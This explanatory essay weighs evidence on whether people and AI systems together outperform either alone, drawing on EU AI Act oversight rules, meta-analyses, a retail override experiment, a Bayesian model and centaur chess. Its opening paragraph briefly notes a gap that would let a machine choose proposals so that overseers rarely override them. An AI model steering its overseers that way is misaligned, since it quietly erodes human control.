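Article 14 requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand what the system can and can't do and interpret its output. According to the text on activemind.legal, they must also be able to disregard or override that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements don't expressly prevent a machine from choosing its proposals so that the overseer rarely wants to override them.

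In July 2026, the European Union postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to self-driving cars, which have their own EU legislation. Since the July amendment, it no longer applies directly to machinery either, including many factory robots. The Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

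The amendment didn't suspend the existing bans, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. It added two more, concerning sexual images and child abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Neither covers steering. The Act's transparency duties, which have generally applied since 2 August 2026, require providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, but not to explain how the system predicts or steers people's decisions.

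## Whether a person and a machine together beat the better one alone

Oversight rules like Article 14 protect a person's power to override a machine, but that power doesn't guarantee better results. If a person's overrides make results worse on average, it may be better to let the machine work alone. If the overrides add information the machine lacks, the machine should invite them, much as the robot in the off-switch game can gain by deferring to a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

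A person and a machine working together can do better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. For example, if a person gets 60% of decisions right and a machine gets 80%, the two together might get 75%. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call a gain over the person alone "augmentation" and a gain over both the person alone and the machine alone "synergy".

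### Results from 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. They compared tasks with different scoring by using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
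| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

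The AI usually helped the person, but using the better of the two alone would have worked better on average. The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results. The difference between creative tasks and decisions, however, was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that someone making a picture or a document can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made a complete decision, and the person then made the final one.

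It mattered even more which of the two was better alone. One group of researchers used the same set-up and an equally accurate AI for two very different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person and the AI made independent errors, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Both pairs therefore had room to improve, but only the pair identifying birds improved much. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who is right about only 55% of the reviews has little basis for overruling the AI.

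Giving people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Dividing the task in advance might work better, but only three experiments tried it. Their average gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell whether dividing the task helps.

Comparing pairs with whichever of the two scored higher alone in the experiment is a little unfair to pairs, because a lucky score by either one raises the standard. A designer also may not know in advance which will be better. And the analysis leaves out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, where a pair might be most useful.

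### What newer studies add

The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, reaches much the same conclusion with far more data. Across 1,955 results, pairs did better than people alone, with an average gain of 0.53. Only 171 of those results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in these the pair did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35. This shortfall is larger than the earlier one of 0.23, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the results don't show that pairs have got worse.

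The results behind the average also vary a lot. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. It also describes work by Liu and colleagues, who tested human-AI pairs on examples unlike those the AI had learned from. The pairs did no better than the AI alone, even though a person might be expected to help most on such examples.

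Other experiments have found that a person and an AI together can beat either one alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. Working with GPT-4o raised their score by an average of 24 percentage points, and working with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 16. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

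*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the negative average reflects too little attention to human learning. This seems plausible, because people can't learn when to overrule an AI unless they find out when it was wrong. A short experiment without feedback may therefore underestimate what an experienced pair could do. But experience won't help much if people never see the outcome, like the doctor who skips the biopsy.

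### Car parts that buyers refused to drop

A field experiment at an American car parts retailer shows that the same people's overrides can help in some cases and hurt in others. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), merchants could overrule a tool that recommended which products to drop. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, they did so 71.24% of the time.

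George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes an experiment at a retailer. A tool predicted demand from local car registrations, weather and sales histories, and flagged products that weren't worth their shelf space. The merchants who bought stock for the stores often wanted to keep those products. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

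Overall, following the overrides lowered profitability by 5.77%. But for products new to the market, it raised profitability by more than 23%. The losses came from mature and declining products, which made up most of the range.

A new part has no sales history for the tool to learn from, but a merchant can ask the manufacturer how it is selling. While cars are under warranty, dealerships handle the repairs and order parts directly from manufacturers such as Bosch, so the manufacturers learn before other retailers which parts wear out. In interviews, the merchants confirmed that they often exchanged this kind of information with suppliers.

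The result suggests a rule of following overrides for new products and ignoring them for old ones. If new products account for 10% of the profit the stores would make by always following the tool, letting merchants override it only for these products would raise total profit by about 2.3%, whereas letting them override it for all products lowered profit by 5.77%. The rule would need its own test, since merchants might behave differently if they knew only some of their overrides counted.

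The experiment compared merchants using the tool with the tool alone, so it doesn't show how the merchants would have done without the tool. But it is good evidence that people can know something useful even when their overrides cause an overall loss.

### Counting the same clue twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains how a person and an AI can gain or lose from combining what each knows. The benefit of giving a person access to an AI is the value of the information it adds, minus the loss from using that information badly. If the person used that information perfectly, the AI could never make them worse off.

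The gain can be large when the two rely on different evidence. Suppose 1 in 1,000 patients has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If we know only that one of them flagged a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%, which could justify treatment when a single flag might not.

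If the doctor and the AI are both reacting to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is much weaker evidence. A doctor who treats it as independent confirmation counts the shadow twice. Psychologists and economists call this correlation neglect.

Amin and colleagues model it with a person and a machine that estimate an unknown number and lose the square of their error. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance, so more precise information leads to smaller errors. Let $\tau_0$ be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, and let $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the precision of the person's and the machine's own information. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the machine's information that the person already has. If the person treats the two sources as independent, the pair's average loss is

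$$L=\frac{T+2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

where $T$ is the sum of the three precisions. If the sources really were independent, $\lambda$ would be 0 and the loss would be $1/T$. Anything above that is the penalty for overlap.

For example, a person and a machine are estimating the price of a house. Measure their errors in units that make the average loss 1 before they have any clues, and let every clue have a precision of 1. Someone who correctly combines $n$ different clues then has an average loss of $1/(1+n)$. The person has three clues and the machine has four, so their losses alone are 0.25 and 0.20. The pair's loss depends on how many clues they share:

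| Shared clues | Pair's loss if the person ignores the overlap | Pair's loss if the person allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.188 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 0.219 | 0.200 |

When the person and the machine share no clues, the pair easily beats either one alone. When they share three, the person has nothing to add, and counting those clues twice makes the pair worse than the machine alone. With one or two shared clues, the pair still beats either one alone, and double counting adds little to the loss. Most of the increase in loss comes from the pair having fewer different clues to work with.

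The last column assumes that the person knows how much their clues overlap with the machine's but sees only the machine's estimate. If the machine also listed its clues, the person could combine all the clues correctly, which would lower the loss with two shared clues from 0.182 to 0.167.

A weak machine can make the person worse off than they were alone. If the machine has only one clue, and the person already has that clue, the loss rises from 0.25 for the person alone to 0.28 for the pair. Amin and colleagues prove that in their model this can happen only when the person already has more than half of the machine's information. They recommend training machines to predict what people miss.

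This is a theory, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real tasks to later work. It also covers only one kind of mistake, and people may make others, such as ignoring good advice or trusting bad advice too much. But it fits the car-parts experiment well, because the merchants' advantage was in products where they had information the tool lacked.

### Amateurs with three computers

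Private information matters less in chess because the player and the engine see the same board. A person's contribution has to come mostly from judging positions better or knowing which engine to trust.

The most famous evidence that a person and a machine together can beat the better one alone comes from a "freestyle" chess tournament in June 2005, where players could use any help they liked. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs from New Hampshire won it with three computers. Steven Cramton was rated 1685 and Zackary Stephen 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters they faced. In the final they beat a team led by the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov by 2.5 points to 1.5.

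Kasparov drew the general lesson from this that weak players with a machine and a good process had proved better than a strong computer alone, and even better than strong players with a machine and a worse process. Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes the passage.

One four-game final, won by a single point, is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The winners also knew more than their ratings suggest. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they describe extensive work on openings and on how each engine judged different kinds of position. Dobrov had evidently prepared for their usual opening, so before the decisive game they switched to one that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games on the tournament's server. In that game, they rejected the move that nearly all their engines preferred and played one that forced Dobrov's queen out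 of position. They had also nearly lost a game in an earlier match.

ChessBase reported that Cramton later qualified for the final of the eighth tournament in the series, so the earlier result was not all luck. Strong players did well too. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* notes that six of the eight quarter-finalists in 2005 were titled players with computers. Only one of the eight was a machine playing alone, and a grandmaster with a weaker machine beat it easily.

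*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) provides better evidence. It followed 112 players across three kinds of tournament. In ordinary chess, a player rated 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win a game. When the same people played with engines, their ratings made almost no difference. Their past results with engines did predict success, and skill at playing with engines was unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at ordinary chess.

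This supports half of Kasparov's claim, namely that a weaker player who is good at working with engines can compete with a grandmaster who isn't. But Krakowski and colleagues compared people with each other, not with engines playing alone. Skill of any kind also had less room to affect results when people played with engines, because 54% of those games were draws, compared with 39% in ordinary chess.

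University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by freestyle teams with about as many by engines from the same years. It uses a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge moves from all eight tournaments, held between 2005 and 2008. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choice, but slightly fewer than half when they were ranked by average error size.

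Neither measure is decisive. A team could choose the same moves as Stockfish because it used an engine that favours similar moves, and many of the engines with the smallest errors had more computing time. The tournament results favour the teams more clearly. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a human-engine pair consistently took first place even though engines were already stronger than any human player.

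### Does a person still help today's engines?

A disciplined player need never do worse than their engine, because they can copy its moves. Doing better has become much harder. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), by the winner of the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes a form of chess in which players may use engines and take days over a move. Hans Berliner, an early champion, finished with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won his title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong tournaments now sometimes end without anyone winning a game.

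Edwards thinks people may still help with very long plans in positions where the pawns are locked. In one game from the championship, it took 37 moves of manoeuvring to make the opponent advance a single pawn. Edwards believed the same plan would eventually win, but it would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and a player can normally claim a draw after 50. The game ended in a draw.

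Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a program that chooses between chess engines, so even that skill no longer has to come from a person. People may still add something at the top of chess, but any advantage they bring is too small to show up often in the results.

### Choosing whom to believe

Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated pairs to study the choice between a person and an engine. Maia, a program trained only on human games to play like a strong amateur, stood in for the person. Its partner was Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself. When the two chose different moves, a third program, the manager, picked between them.

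They first used a version of Leela that was slightly weaker than Maia. Each pair played 1,000 games against another engine and scored 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw:

| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Pair, with an expert engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Pair, with a manager trained on this pair's results | 0.54 |
| Pair, with a manager that could simulate how the game would go | 0.80 |

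Choosing at random between Maia and Leela gave a score between theirs, so having two different players wasn't enough to beat the better one. The manager also had to choose the right player at the right time.

The strongest expert would have scored 0.94 playing alone, but when it chose between Maia's and Leela's moves, the pair scored only about 0.50. It evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it could choose a strong move that Maia and Leela couldn't follow up. The standard advice to a forgetful patient or a doctor with bad habits fails for the same reason. The trained manager chose between the players using only the position, not their proposed moves. It had learned which player tended to do better in similar positions.

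The researchers then repeated the test with stronger versions of Leela and a stronger opponent. Both the expert and the trained manager could still beat Leela alone when the gap between the partners was moderate, but neither could when it was larger. The simulating manager still found gains, mainly by following Maia in a few important positions.

Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that even a much weaker partner has a lot to contribute, if someone could tell when it would help. That may be too optimistic, because the simulating manager knew exactly how the opponent would reply and so could probably have gained from choosing between almost any two players. The simulations also included no real people, who can explain their ideas or change their minds after seeing the engine's move. But the results fit the meta-analysis, where pairs tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better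 than the person.

### What stronger machines change

Better machines leave fewer cases where a person's judgment improves the result. In the house example, suppose the machine now has 20 clues, including two of the person's three. The machine's loss alone is 0.0476, but the pair's loss is 0.0486 if the person combines the two estimates and ignores the overlap. The person still has one clue the machine lacks, but counting the other two twice raises the loss by more than that clue lowers it.

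Amin and colleagues conclude that, if there is any overlap, full automation eventually wins unless people get better at using the machine. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) relays the writer Gwern's blunter prediction that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years, because the human soon becomes a liability. A commenter objected that games with full information and limited options are a poor guide to everything else people do. Gwern replied that Kasparov and others had generalized from chess first.

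The objection is a good one, because more computing power doesn't give a machine information it can't access, such as what a supplier told a merchant over a drink. In the house example, adding only the person's private clue to the machine's 20 clues would reduce the loss to 0.0455, lower than either of the other results. So the machine should ask for the clue instead of the person's overall estimate. George Mason University suggests a similar division of work for the retailer, in which merchants choose the products and the algorithm decides which stores get them.

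People may lose the advantage that private knowledge gives them. The merchants' advantage disappeared once products had a sales history, and a machine with new sensors or access to suppliers' data could learn some of what only people know now. How much a person can add therefore depends on what the person and the machine can each observe, as well as on how capable the machine is.

Performing better also doesn't give a machine the right to decide. The experiments score everyone on a fixed measure, such as accuracy or profit. If the measure were travel time, a passenger who left the motorway for a view of the sea would score worse, even if they preferred the slower route. A patient has the right to refuse a treatment that would probably lengthen their life, even if a machine predicts survival better than they do. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing the pair with the person alone makes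 sense when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or when the AI's aims don't match people's values. On average, pairs do much better than people alone.
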